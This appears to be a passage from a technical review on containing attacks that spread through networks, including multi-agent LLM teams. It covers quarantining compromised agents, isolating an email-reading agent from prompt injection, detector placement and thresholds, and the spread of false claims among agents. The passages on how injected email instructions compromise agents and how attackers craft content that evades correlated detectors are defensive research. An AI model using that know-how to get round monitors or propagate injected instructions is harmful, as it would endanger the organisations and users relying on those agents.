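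Read-only goals prevent an agent from making even harmless permanent changes to how it works on its own. If a user asks for shorter reports from now on, a person or a separate program has to approve the change. The agent can still save false facts in its ordinary notes and rely on them later. Deleting notes after a set period limits the damage but also removes useful information.

Defenders quarantine an agent when the other defences have failed. They stop the agent, withdraw its credentials and isolate the files and unsent messages it produced since it was last known to be clean. Restarting the agent isn't enough if it then reads the same infected file.

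Ejecting the wrong agents can make matters worse. When attackers gave GPT-4o-mini agents misleading prompts about maths problems, 18.0% of undefended agents gave wrong answers after three rounds, compared with 35.7% under AgentXposed-Kick, a defence that ejects suspected agents. An attacker might also exploit quarantine by making an honest agent repeat suspicious text, so that the defence removes an agent the team needs. Pausing an agent's sensitive actions while a person investigates is less disruptive than shutting the agent down, but the agent can still send ordinary messages.

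### Choosing defences for a team of six

Suppose a company uses six agents to deal with its suppliers. Only one reads outside email, and another handles payments. All six use the same model and share a message channel. An attacker has found wording that compromises this model half the time, and a compromised agent passes it on 80% of the time. The chance that a malicious email compromises the mail reader, which then directly compromises the payment agent, is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%. Routes through the other four agents raise the payment agent's risk further.

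The company's most useful step is to keep email text away from the other five agents. The table shows one way to do this.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can write or send |
|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Outside email | A form with fixed fields, and draft replies for a person to send |
| Coordinator | Forms | Tasks chosen from a fixed list |
| Order checker | Forms and order records | "Match" or "no match" |
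| File clerk | Order numbers | Attachments, moved unopened into the right folder |
| Payment agent | Forms that match an order | Payments to approved accounts |
| Report writer | Order and payment records | A monthly report |

The form has fields for the order number, the amount and the type of request, which the mail reader chooses from a list. The software rejects anything else, so an instruction in an email can't reach the other agents through the form. The company also has to close unintended routes, such as a shared cache or a folder that the mail reader can edit.

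Some emails won't fit the form. The company could add a notes field for the coordinator to read, but an attacker can make every malicious email unusual enough to need a note. The coordinator's risk from those emails would then stay at 20%, not fall to 2%, even if only one email in ten needed a note overall. It is safer to send unusual emails to a person, who would handle about 20 a day if the company receives 200.

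The mail reader should use the model that best resists prompt injection, even if it costs more, because it is the only agent that reads text from strangers. It should also clear its context after each email. Otherwise, an instruction in one supplier's email could affect the reply to another supplier and perhaps reach that supplier's own AI assistant. The agent will have to reread earlier messages when a conversation continues, but this adds little work.

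A graph-based detector would add little here. The company already knows where an attack by email would start, the agents' roles aren't interchangeable, and a payment could go out before the first round of messages ends. The detector would make more sense for a large team of similar agents that need to exchange free text.

The form doesn't protect the company from a false invoice. A criminal who has taken over a supplier's email account could quote a real order number and the correct amount, then ask for payment to a new bank account. No agent should be able to edit the list of approved accounts. An employee should make each change, and only after phoning the supplier on a number the company already has. The call takes a few minutes, but it works even when the email contains no hidden instructions.

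## Deciding where detectors go and how strict each should be

A social network has to let people post freely. It can't make them communicate through fixed forms, as a company can with six agents, so it has to rely on detectors to stop malicious posts from spreading. In his lecture slides *Detection Games*, Vorobeychik splits this task into deciding where to place the detectors and how to configure them.

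Many detectors estimate the probability that a post is malicious and block the post if the estimate is above a *threshold*. A lower threshold makes the detector stricter, so it misses fewer malicious posts but blocks more harmless ones.

### Why one threshold doesn't suit every node

Yu and colleagues point out that mistakes do more harm where a post would spread further. This alone doesn't justify a different threshold at a hub, because missing a malicious post and blocking a harmless one both do more harm there. Let p be the score, read as the probability that a post is malicious, and suppose that a malicious post does as much harm per reader as a harmless one does good. If either would reach 200 people from the hub, the detector should block the post when 200p > 200(1 − p), or p > 0.5. The threshold is the same at a quiet account where either would reach only 2 people. But if a malicious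 post would reach 200 people from the hub and a harmless one only 100, the detector should block when 200p > 100(1 − p), so the best threshold falls to one-third. The threshold should also be lower at nodes that attackers favour, unless the score already accounts for this. Attackers who can choose where to start will tend to favour hubs, while harmless posts can start anywhere.

An average over the whole network can hide serious mistakes. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026) simulated 240 users in six communities, with a regulator that punished users whom a classifier labelled dangerous. The users' average payoff was almost the same with a classifier that raised many false alarms (2.216) as with a perfect one (2.213). But the paper's measure of loss, which counts mistakes about the users who connect communities, was more than twice as high with the false alarms (0.088)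 as with the perfect classifier (0.039). The contrast comes partly from how the paper defined the two measures, and the ordinary error rate for all users also revealed the problem. A defender should at least track errors directly, and preferably weight them by how far each post would have spread.

### Three detectors in a row

Suppose a malicious post has to pass three detectors to reach its target, and each detector misses 30% of malicious posts. If their errors are independent, 0.3³ = 2.7% get through. If the detectors are identical, 30% get through, the same as with one detector.

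Detectors with independent errors stop more attacks together than identical detectors do, but they also block more harmless posts. If every post must pass three detectors, and each detector blocks 5% of harmless posts, then three independent detectors together block 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of harmless posts, while three identical ones block only 5%.

The defender can respond by making each detector more lenient. Suppose a higher threshold reduces each detector's false-alarm rate to 1.7% but makes it miss 45% of malicious posts. Three independent detectors then block about 5% of harmless posts and let through 0.45³, or 9.1%, of malicious ones. That is much better than a single detector that also blocks about 5% of harmless posts but misses 30% of malicious ones. A detector can therefore be lenient if several others come after it, but the last one before an important target should be strict.

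Real detectors probably fall between independent and identical. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two language models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models tend to have more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

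Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. If three detectors gave one shared verdict 77% of the time and judged independently otherwise, about 24% of malicious posts would get through, rather than the 2.7% expected if they always judged independently. This is only an illustration, because none of these studies tested detectors of malicious content. An attacker could also look for a post that all three detectors miss, which would make their misses more alike.

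A detector further along the route also can't help the people who have already seen the post. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) found that about 90% of the Facebook posts that disappeared, most of which Facebook probably removed, were gone within 30 hours. But posts usually get most of their engagement before the typical removal time.

### Where to put a limited number of detectors

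Thorough monitoring takes experts' time, so a defender may be able to monitor only a few nodes. *Monitoring stealthy diffusion* (Haghtalab, Laszka and colleagues, 2017) studies how to choose them when the attacker wants to reach one target without being noticed. Its example is Stuxnet, a worm that had to stay hidden until it reached the uranium centrifuges it damaged in Iran. In the paper's model, an attack starts at one node and spreads along each link with a given probability. The defender wins if the attack reaches a monitored node before it reaches the target.

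If the attack starts at a random node and the odds for each entry node are known, adding monitors has diminishing returns. As in influence maximisation, a greedy method, which adds the most helpful monitor at each step, therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible chance of detection, minus a small error.

The problem is much harder if the attacker sees the monitors before choosing where to start. Suppose there are two entry nodes, each with its own route to the target, and every link always transmits the attack. The attacker always fails if both routes have a monitor, but always succeeds if only one does, by taking the unmonitored route. Adding the first monitor therefore brings no benefit by itself, so a greedy method has no basis for placing it on either route.

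Haghtalab and colleagues show that finding a set of monitors with any guaranteed fraction of the best result is NP-hard in this case. A defender can get a guarantee by choosing a good set of monitors for each entry node and using all the sets together, but this may take many monitors. With ten entry nodes, matching 90% of what the best four monitors could achieve takes up to 10 × 4 × ln 10, or about 92 monitors.

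Simple methods did better in tests than these proofs might suggest. On random networks of 100 nodes and a map of the internet with 68,526 nodes, the greedy method did nearly as well as possible against random attacks. On the internet map, monitors beyond the fourth added little. Two greedy methods also worked well against an attacker who saw the monitors, although both can fail badly on some networks. Each test had only ten possible entry nodes and ten possible places for monitors, so a defender with thousands of options might do worse.

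These monitors never miss an attack that reaches them, though they may take time to notice it. *Provable Non-Convex Optimization and Algorithm Validation via Submodularity* (2019) describes a related problem in which the defender also chooses how much energy x to give each sensor. A sensor detects an event with probability 1 − (1 − p)ˣ, where p is the chance of detection with one unit of energy. If p is 0.3, three units raise the chance to 66%. The defender can choose locations and sensitivity in one calculation, but the model has no attacker, and extra sensitivity uses energy rather than causing false alarms.

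### When content affects how fast it spreads

Yu and colleagues put a detector at every node and choose a threshold for each. In their model, a list of numbers x describes a post's features, and each link e has its own list wₑ, which sets how much each feature speeds the post along that link. The product wₑ·x multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The probability that the post has crossed the link by time t is

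1 − exp(−½t²(wₑ·x))

If wₑ·x is 1, the post has a 39% chance of crossing by time 1. If an attacker rewrites the post so that wₑ·x is 4, the chance rises to 86%.

A post reaches every node that it can get to within a time limit, but it stops at any node whose detector flags it. Let Θ be the list of all the thresholds, and let σ(i, Θ, x) be the average number of nodes that post x reaches from node i. The defender chooses Θ to maximise

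α Σ σ(i, Θ, x) − (1 − α) Σ σ(s, Θ, z(x))

The first sum covers all harmless posts x and all starting nodes i. The second covers all malicious posts x, where s is the attacker's starting node and z(x) is the altered post. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the defender values the spread of harmless posts. Setting α to 0.5 doesn't weight the two kinds of post equally, because the first sum counts each harmless post once for every starting node, while the second counts each malicious post only once.

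For each malicious post, the attacker chooses a starting node i and an altered version z that maximise σ(i, Θ, z), subject to

‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, and no detector in the network flags z

where ε limits how far the altered post can differ from the original. If no altered version meets both conditions, the attacker sends the original.

The second condition makes the model's attacker too cautious. A real attacker would not mind if one remote detector flagged a post that had already reached thousands of people. In the model, one very strict detector at an unimportant node could rule out every altered version, so the attacker would have to use the original, which the other detectors are more likely to catch. The model may therefore make a set of thresholds look more effective than it would be in practice.

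### Solving for the thresholds

Placing detectors and setting their thresholds is a *two-level programme*, because the defender's calculation includes the attacker's. Changing any threshold can change the best attack, and no simple formula gives the average reach σ.

Yu and colleagues first suppose that the defender knows where the attack will start. They arrange the other nodes in layers by their distance from that node, and replace the attacker's reach with a weighted sum of link speeds:

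Σₗ kₗ Σ wₑ·z, where the inner sum covers the links into layer l

The weights kₗ can shrink with distance so that nearby links count more. The defender uses a similar sum, but counts only links to nodes whose own detectors would let the post through. This sum is a crude substitute for reach because it counts a node in the third layer even if a detector in the second would have stopped the post. It therefore leaves out much of the protection that detectors in a row provide.

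Once Yu and colleagues also replace each detector's yes-or-no decision with a smooth function, the attacker's problem is convex. A set of equations and inequalities called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions then identifies the best altered post. Any small change that would speed up that post would also break one of the attacker's limits. The researchers replace the attacker's search with these conditions, which turns the two-level problem into a single-level one.

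The defender still needs to know how the best attack would change if a threshold moved. Write the equations as F(Θ, v) = 0, where v contains the altered post and some extra variables that measure how much each limit restricts the attacker. When Θ changes slightly, v has to change so that F stays at zero. The implicit function theorem gives the rate of change:

dv/dΘ = −(∂F/∂v)⁻¹ ∂F/∂Θ

Suppose a detector adds up a post's features into a raw score r, converts r into a probability with the logistic function, and passes the post if that probability is no higher than a threshold θ. The post then passes if r is no higher than ln(θ/(1 − θ)). If the attacker keeps r exactly at this limit, dr/dθ = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 when θ is 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.49 therefore forces the attacker to lower r by about 0.04, perhaps by using features that spread less well.

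With these rates, the defender can move all the thresholds a small step in the direction that helps most, recalculate the attack and repeat. To drop the assumption of a known starting node, Yu and colleagues run the procedure once for every node, which produces 64 sets of thresholds for a network of 64 nodes. They then let the attacker choose the best starting node and altered posts against each set, and keep the set that gives the defender the best result. It may not be the best possible set, because they design each one for an attack from a single node.

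### What the experiment found

Yu and colleagues tested the method on 4,601 emails, each described by 57 features. They trained a classifier on 3,681, set the thresholds on 460 and tested on the remaining 460. They simulated the spread on artificial networks of 64 nodes. Some were dominated by hubs, and others were *small-world* networks, which combine tight local groups with short routes across the network.

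Every feature was scaled to between 0 and 1, and the attacker's budget, measured as a squared distance, ranged from 0.001 to 0.01. At the largest budget, the attacker could change one feature by 10% of its range, or all 57 features by about 1.3% of their ranges.

The researchers compared their method with three others. The baseline used the same classifier everywhere with a threshold of 0.5. The second repeatedly retrained the classifier on attacked emails but kept the threshold at 0.5. The third adjusted the threshold at one node, chosen using unaltered emails. The results appear only as bar charts, and each bar is an average over ten random networks.

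The new method gave the defender the best result at every attack budget except the smallest, where the attacker could change almost nothing. Its advantage was greatest at the largest budget and in networks dominated by hubs. Adjusting a single threshold generally came second and often beat retraining, even though it didn't account for how the attacker would respond.

It's hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from letting thresholds differ. The researchers didn't test a single shared threshold chosen with the attacker in mind, and each of the other methods left at least 63 of the 64 thresholds at 0.5. Adjusting one threshold may also have worked well partly because the attacker is overcautious, so one strict detector can stop it from altering a post.

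The experiment also doesn't show the benefit of detectors with independent errors. Every node used the same scores and only the thresholds differed, so an email that passed the strictest detector on its route would pass all the others. This is closer to the 30% case than to the 2.7% case in the example of three detectors in a row.

Yu and colleagues modelled the spread using random link weights, so the data don't show which kinds of email people would pass on. The attacker and the defender both knew all these weights, and the attacker also knew every threshold. The network had only 64 nodes, and checking every starting node against every other would take far more computation on a network with millions of users.

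Itkin found a different pattern in hub-dominated networks. In Itkin's model, the regulator could punish well-connected users more heavily when the classifier labelled them dangerous. This reduced radical behaviour among those users from 29.6% to 25.9% in random networks and from 25.1% to 23.2% in networks with separate communities, but had no detectable effect in hub-dominated ones. The two results don't contradict each other, because Itkin's regulator punished people rather than blocking posts, and users couldn't disguise their content. But they do suggest that being stricter at hubs doesn't always help.

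### Uncertain spread and hidden thresholds

Other studies relax some of these assumptions, but none described here relaxes them all in the full model that Yu and colleagues use. *Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion* (Tang, 2018) drops the assumption that the probabilities of spread are fixed. In its model, the attacker can change them on a limited number of links, within a set range for each, for example by offering people a reward for forwarding an infected file.

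Tang's defender also chooses monitors at random. In the example with two routes, a fixed monitor catches no attacks because the attacker takes the other route. If the defender tosses a coin each time to choose which route to monitor, half the attacks fail, even if the attacker knows about the coin. To find good odds in a large network, Tang starts with a few sets of monitors and a few attacks and calculates the best odds for each side. The method then adds the set of monitors that works best against the attacker's odds and the attack that works best against the defender's, recalculates, and repeats until neither side can improve. Finding the best set of monitors is NP-hard, so Tang uses an approximation.

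Defenders can randomise thresholds too. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) models a defender who counts attacks on a file server to judge whether the attacker is a spy or a spammer. The defender's best strategy is to choose at random from a set of thresholds, some of them very high. For example, if a social network blocks posts that score above 0.5, a post scoring 0.49 always gets through. If the threshold is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the post gets through only half the time. But an attacker who can keep resending the post will eventually succeed, and users may object if a harmless post is allowed one day and blocked the next.

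A defender can also measure some of what these models assume. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), Hammar and Stadler collect statistics from a digital twin, a working copy of a computer network. They use the statistics in a simulator to learn thresholds for responding to an intrusion, then test the thresholds on the twin. This works for a company's computers, but it would be harder to do for a social network because a defender can't easily copy the users.

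Changing only the thresholds can't help much if the scores are poor. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) tested a system in which servers on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, help each other detect harmful posts. In one test, when each server worked with random partners, the average F1 score was 10.9% better than with separate classifiers. With a more selective method, it was 21.8% better. The labels came from Perspective, an automated scoring tool, so the test measured agreement with another classifier. Working together might make the servers' mistakes more alike, which would reduce the benefit of passing a post through several of them.

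Even with good scores, finding the best thresholds for several detectors takes a lot of computation, as *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) notes. Vorobeychik describes a simpler method for sensors in an industrial plant. The defender calculates the worst attack, lowers the thresholds where it does the most damage, and raises them where it does the least to keep the total number of false alarms the same. The defender repeats this until the damage stops falling. In a simulated chemical plant, this method greatly reduced the damage at most of the vulnerable sensors.

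Staff may still be unable to check every alert. If they always check the same types of alert first, an attacker can choose an attack that triggers only the type they check last. Vorobeychik therefore recommends choosing the order at random, with odds that account for the attacker's likely response.

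## Cutting links and isolating nodes

Besides using detectors to block malicious content, a defender can change the network itself, before an attack or while one is spreading. *Protecting* a node makes it resist the attack, so it can keep working without passing the attack on. *Isolating* a node cuts all its links, which stops the spread equally well but also stops the node's work. The defender can also cut single links, or split the network into compartments with no links between them.

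### Protecting a node or cutting a link

In the epidemic model, a lower spectral radius λ₁ means an attack needs a higher transmission rate to persist. The five-node star and five-node ring both start with a λ₁ of 2, but the same change affects them differently.

| Network and change | Spectral radius | Epidemic threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Star or ring, no change | 2 | 0.50 |
| Star, hub protected | 0 | No spread possible |
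| Star, one leaf protected or one link cut | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Ring, any node protected | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| Ring, any link cut | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Ring, two links cut to leave groups of two and three | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Protecting the hub of the star leaves four nodes that can't reach one another. Protecting a node in the ring leaves a line of four that an attack can still travel along. The star is therefore easier to defend, but only if the defender knows which node is the hub, because protecting a leaf helps no more than cutting one link.

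Defences rarely stop every attack. If a share s of the attacks on the hub still succeeds, the star's spectral radius is 2√s. A defence that stops half of them lowers the radius from 2 to 1.41, as does cutting two of the hub's four links. The partial defence is the better choice if it requires few resources, because all four leaves can still use the hub.

### Choosing among many nodes

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten nodes from 1,000, and no known method finds the best set quickly in every network. Even checking whether protecting a given number of nodes can reduce the spectral radius to zero is hard. The spectral radius is zero only if no two unprotected nodes share a link, so the protected nodes must touch every link. Deciding whether that many nodes can do so is the *vertex cover* problem, which is NP-hard.

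Greedy spectral methods use the *leading eigenvector* v, which gives the relative sizes that an early outbreak settles into across the nodes. If links run both ways and the squares of the entries in v add up to 1, cutting the link between nodes i and j lowers λ₁ by roughly 2vᵢvⱼ, and protecting node i lowers it by roughly 2λ₁vᵢ². The defender protects the node with the largest estimated reduction, recalculates v for the remaining network and repeats.

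In the star, the hub's entry is 0.71 and each leaf's is 0.35. The estimated reduction is 2 for the hub, which is exact, and 0.5 for a leaf, which is nearly twice the true figure of 0.27. The estimates are rough, but they rank the nodes correctly.

The spectral radius, λ₁, describes only the part of the network where an attack spreads most easily. Suppose a company has two departments, each a five-node star, with no links between them. Protecting one hub stops an attack from spreading within that department, but λ₁ for the company stays at 2 because the other department hasn't changed. A defender who looked only at the company-wide value would see no benefit, so it makes sense to calculate λ₁ for each separate part as well.

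### Splitting the network into compartments

Dividing a network into compartments limits the damage even if every attempt to spread succeeds. When two cuts divide the five-node ring into groups of two and three, an attack that enters at one node can compromise at most three nodes. If the two cuts instead isolate a single node, the other four stay connected, and an attack that enters at one of them can compromise all four.

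The benefit of dividing a network into compartments can be small compared with the disruption. In the contact network from Haslemere, separating the eight communities completely would raise the lowest threshold only from about 0.16 to 0.20. Compartments are more useful when a defender can't estimate the transmission rate, or when even a brief outbreak would do serious harm. They don't protect against a common cause, such as one malicious email sent to an agent in every compartment.

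### Removing suspects who may be innocent

A defender removing malicious accounts usually has only a probability that each account is malicious. Yu and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Removal of Malicious Nodes from Networks*, penalize three kinds of harm: α₁ for each honest node removed, α₂ for each link cut between honest nodes, and α₃ for each remaining link between an honest node and a malicious one.

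Suppose a suspected account has ten honest neighbours, all of whom will stay. If the probability that it is malicious is p, the expected loss is (1 − p)(α₁ + 10α₂) from removing it and 10pα₃ from keeping it. With equal penalties, the defender should remove it when p exceeds 52%. With α₁ = 0.2, α₂ = 0.7 and α₃ = 0.1, a combination Yu and Vorobeychik tested, the threshold rises to 88% because cutting honest links carries a much larger penalty.

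When several neighbours are under suspicion, the best decision about one depends on the decisions about the others, and finding the best set to remove is NP-hard. An earlier method by the same researchers, MINT, finds an approximate answer but treats the estimated probabilities as correct. The robust version assumes that they may be wrong within a range and chooses the set with the lowest worst-case expected loss. In the example with the 88% threshold, suppose the estimate could be wrong by ten percentage points in either direction. The defender should then remove the account only if the estimate exceeds about 96%, because wrongly removing it does more harm than wrongly keeping it.

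For a whole network, Yu and Vorobeychik limit the combined error instead of setting a range for each node:

(μ − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (μ − μ̂) ≤ γ₁

Here μ̂ lists the estimated probabilities, μ lists the possible true ones, and Σ̂ describes how uncertain the estimates are and how their errors are correlated. A second condition limits how widely the possible values spread around the estimates. The researchers solve this problem by replacing the worst-case search with its dual, as in the robust Markov network, then allowing fractional removals and rounding the result.

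The guarantee can require the defender to be very cautious. For 128 nodes with a standard deviation of 0.1 each, estimated from five samples, Yu and Vorobeychik calculate that γ₁ must be at least 1,012 for 95% confidence. By itself, that limit would allow ten nodes with an estimated probability of 0 to have a true probability of 1.

Yu and Vorobeychik tested both methods on artificial networks of 128 nodes and on samples of 500 Facebook users. They made a tenth of the nodes malicious and estimated the probabilities from spam or hate speech data. In one set of tests on the artificial networks, they gave the malicious nodes the positions with the most distinct neighbours, as an attacker might. The robust method had a lower average loss than MINT in all of these tests. It also did better when the positions were random, except in a few cases without added estimation error.

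The results appear only as bar charts, so it's hard to say how large the advantage is. The attackers chose their positions but didn't adapt to the removals. The objective counts only direct links to malicious nodes, so it doesn't measure how far an attack would spread beyond the first honest neighbour.

### Learning which nodes to protect

Cunningham and Tucker (2024), in *Mitigating Cascading Effects in Large Adversarial Graph Environments*, study attacks whose effects spread beyond the nodes first attacked. An attacker picks two nodes and a defender protects two, without either seeing the other's choice. An attacked node fails unless the defender protected it, and the failure then spreads. In one version, a node fails once a set share of its neighbours has failed, much as agents change their decision in a majority vote. In the other, the work of failed nodes moves to other nodes and may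 overload them.

With 25 nodes, each side has 300 possible pairs, which makes 90,000 combinations. The number of combinations rises to 24.5 million with 100 nodes and about 250 billion with 1,000. Cunningham and Tucker therefore draw random groups of five nodes, simulate every combination within each group, and train a neural network on the results. The neural network then predicts the outcome for pairs that never appeared together.

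Combining the results of separate simulations produces extra training examples without running new ones. Suppose that attacking node A brings down B and C, and in a separate trial, attacking D brings down E. If no other node would fail with all five down, attacking A and D together must produce exactly those five failures. Checking whether any other node would fail took about half as long as running a new simulation.

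The researchers compared their method with a faster one that mixes random choices with a ranking of the most central nodes. They measured *exploitability*, the total amount the two sides could gain if each switched to its best response to the other. Measured in failed nodes, exploitability fell from 2.8 to 0.14 in the 25-node network, but only from 7.2 to 6.4 with 100 nodes and from 5.9 to 5.1 with 1,000.

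The method therefore gave only a modest advantage on the large networks the researchers designed it for. Simpler versions of the neural network did slightly worse than the ranking method at 1,000 nodes, although the paper claims that all versions beat it. The researchers also measured exploitability using opponents that had to learn their responses, and better opponents might have found larger weaknesses. Protection is also weaker here than in the spectral calculations, because it stops only the initial attack, and a protected node can still fail when its neighbours do.

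### Adding a safeguard instead of cutting a link

Sometimes a defender can make an attack harder by adding a component. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on the Security of Interdependent Systems*, model an attacker who must compromise one component after another to reach a target. Spending x on component i reduces the chance of compromising it to

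pᵢ = pᵢ⁰ e^(−κᵢx)

where pᵢ⁰ is the chance without spending and κᵢ measures how well the component responds to it. If κ is 1, one unit of spending leaves 37% of the original chance, while if κ is 3, it leaves only 5%. The defender divides a budget among the components, and the attacker then chooses the route with the highest expected loss.

Adding a safeguard along an attack route usually helps, because the attacker has one more component to defeat. But it can backfire if the safeguard is valuable to an attacker, such as a checking agent that stores everybody's passwords. Adding a new way in, such as a Bluetooth connection, raises the expected loss.

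A backup can make a system easier or harder to attack, depending on how the system uses it. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of compromising each of two payment agents, and the agents fail independently. If either agent can make a payment alone, an attacker who tries both succeeds 36% of the time. If both have to approve every payment, the attacker succeeds only 4% of the time. If the agents use the same model and always fail together, the chance is 20% in either case. Oruganti and colleagues likewise find that a backup generally raises the expected loss when it opens another route, but can lower it when the attacker has to compromise both components.

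Their results also suggest that guarding only the entry nodes can be a mistake. In an industrial control system with two entry points, every route to the target passes through the same inner firewall. The expected loss was 587 when the defender split the budget between the entry points and the firewall, compared with about 20,900 when the defender protected only the entry points. The entry-only plan, as reported, used 4.5 of the 5 available units, but using the rest would not have closed such a large gap. The exact ratio means little because the researchers chose the losses partly by judgement. In a second case, based on attacks on a real car, requiring confirmation through another server lowered the expected loss by only about 6%.

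### False claims in three topologies

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tested how false claims spread among six language-model agents in a ring, a fully connected network and a *scale-free* network, in which a few hubs have most of the links. The agents answered 1,317 factual questions and read their neighbours' answers over five rounds, while an attacker introduced false claims.

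The defence gives less weight to agents that make false claims, checks claims against outside evidence and temporarily isolates the worst agents. In the table, "growth" is the rate of false claims in the last round divided by the rate in the first.

| Topology | Growth, no defence | Growth, defended | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1.18 | 0.94 | 84.2% | 88.1% |
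| Fully connected | 1.37 | 1.01 | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Scale-free | 1.45 | 1.12 | 79.5% | 84.1% |

The ring's low growth fits the finding by Papadopoulos and colleagues that ideas spread less when they pass through a middle agent. It is harder to explain why growth was higher in the scale-free network than in the fully connected one. A scale-free network is a fully connected one with some links missing, and in the epidemic model, removing links cannot increase the spread. Jamshidi attributes the result to hubs that pass false claims to many agents. Agents in the fully connected network may also have heard more correct answers, which would have helped them reject false ones.

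Even with the defence, false claims in the scale-free network grew by 12%, but Jamshidi reports a reproduction number of 0.92 there, which would normally mean that the spread dies out. This number is an average over all the agents, so it can hide the effect of a hub. For the five-node star with β = 0.3, the same average is 0.48, while β times the spectral radius is 0.6.

Isolation contributed less than the other parts of the defence. In a test of each part alone, isolating agents reduced the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 10.4%, while checking claims reduced it to 8.9%. All the parts together reduced it to 7.2%, but this benefit disappeared when 30% of the checker's verdicts were wrong.

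Stopping the agents' discussion after one round gave about the same accuracy as using the full defence for five. Without any defence, accuracy was 86.4% after one round and 81.2% after five. With the full defence, it was 86.7% after five rounds. A defender could therefore try stopping the discussion early before adopting a more complicated system.

These results need independent confirmation. A network of six agents is very small for comparing topologies. The paper also gives the same growth figures, 1.45 and 1.12, for a different experiment in which the attacker corrupts the checker. Its tables are inconsistent about which Qwen model some agents used.

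### What a sparser network loses

Cutting links can make agents less accurate, because the links that carry attacks also carry corrections. Suppose five agents each answer a question correctly 80% of the time, independently, and each then adopts the majority answer among its own and its neighbours'. In a fully connected network, each agent counts five answers and its final answer is right 94% of the time. In a ring, each agent counts three answers and its final answer is right 90% of the time.

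If an attacker makes one agent always give the same wrong answer, the honest agents are right 82% of the time in the fully connected network but only 77% in the ring, where two of them count the false answer as one of only three votes. With two compromised agents, the honest agents' accuracy falls to 51% in the fully connected network. In the ring, it is 73% if the compromised agents are neighbours and 43% if they aren't. These figures are for a single vote. Over many rounds, a false answer can spread much further in the fully connected network.

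The same conflict arises in joint training. Trimming extreme values works for a participant only if it has enough honest neighbours, so cutting links to slow an attack can disable the defence that was containing it.

Jamshidi's tests give some idea of what a team loses when some of its agents are isolated. When the defence isolated any agent that made more than 20% false claims, it disabled an average of 1.2 of the six agents, and the team was 86.7% accurate. With a limit of 10%, it disabled an average of 1.9 agents and false claims became rarer, but accuracy fell to 84.1%, perhaps because the team also lost useful answers. Jamshidi doesn't report how each topology performed without an attack, so the results don't show what a company would lose by using a ring for everyday work.

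Isolation can also delay recovery. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, warned agents often persuaded compromised ones to delete a malicious instruction, which they can't do once the compromised agents are isolated. A defender could block a suspect agent's outgoing messages but still let it receive corrections from a trusted agent. This stops the suspect agent from infecting its neighbours, although someone still needs to check its files before reopening its links.

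## Sharing the cost of protection between separate owners

Many networks have no single defender who can spend money wherever it does the most good. Hospitals that train a model together have separate budgets, and so do the owners of Mastodon's independent servers. An owner who pays for protection also makes its neighbours safer at no cost to them, so owners who each spend sensibly for themselves can leave the whole network badly protected.

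### Two owners who wait for each other

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this problem as a game in which each owner decides whether to buy protection. An unprotected owner has a probability p of suffering a loss L through its own failure, and a probability q of suffering that loss because an unprotected neighbour passes on a failure. Protection costs c and removes only the direct risk. For example, an airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in but may not have time to screen bags arriving from other airlines. A second failure would not add to the loss, because the first would already have destroyed the plane.

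Suppose L is 100, p is 0.2, q is 0.1 and c is 19. The table shows one owner's expected cost, including protection.

| | Neighbour protects | Neighbour doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| Owner protects | 19 | 29 |
| Owner doesn't protect | 20 | 28 |

If neither owner protects its system, each expects to lose 20 through its own failure and 8 through its neighbour's. The second figure is 8 rather than 10 because in a fifth of cases the owner's own failure has already caused the loss.

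If both owners protected, each would have an expected cost of 19 instead of 28. But an owner who protects alone has an expected cost of 29, so neither has a reason to protect first. Protection costs 19, and protecting alone lowers an owner's expected loss by only pL(1 − q) = 18, because a tenth of the time the neighbour's failure would have caused the loss anyway.

If protection cost less than 18, each owner would buy it whatever the other did. At a cost between 18 and 20, each would buy it if it expected the other to, so a believable promise may be enough to get both to buy it. Between 20 and 28, both would still gain if both bought it, but each would do better by letting the other pay, so neither has much reason to trust the other's promise.

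### Why larger networks can be worse

The incentive to protect shrinks quickly if one unprotected owner can infect all the others, as with a computer virus. When nobody else in a network of n owners protects, protection is worth

pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

to the one owner who buys it. With the same numbers, that is 18 for two owners, about 7.7 for ten and about 0.11 for fifty. Airlines don't have this problem to the same degree, because a dangerous bag can move to only one other airline. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for airlines, protection is still worth about 18.1 however many airlines there are.

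### Spending too little at the hub

*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) models owners who choose how much protection to buy. The owner of node i pays c(sᵢ) for a probability sᵢ of resisting an attack, and each equal increase in sᵢ costs more than the last. The attack starts at a random node and spreads along every link except through nodes that resist.

Let Rᵢ be the probability that the attack reaches owner i, and count the loss as 1. The owner's expected loss is (1 − sᵢ)Rᵢ, so it buys protection until the cost of a little more equals the benefit to itself:

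c′(sᵢ) = Rᵢ

The best choice for the whole network, given what the others have bought, also counts the benefit to them:

c′(sᵢ) = Rᵢ + Σⱼ(1 − sⱼ)Qⱼᵢ

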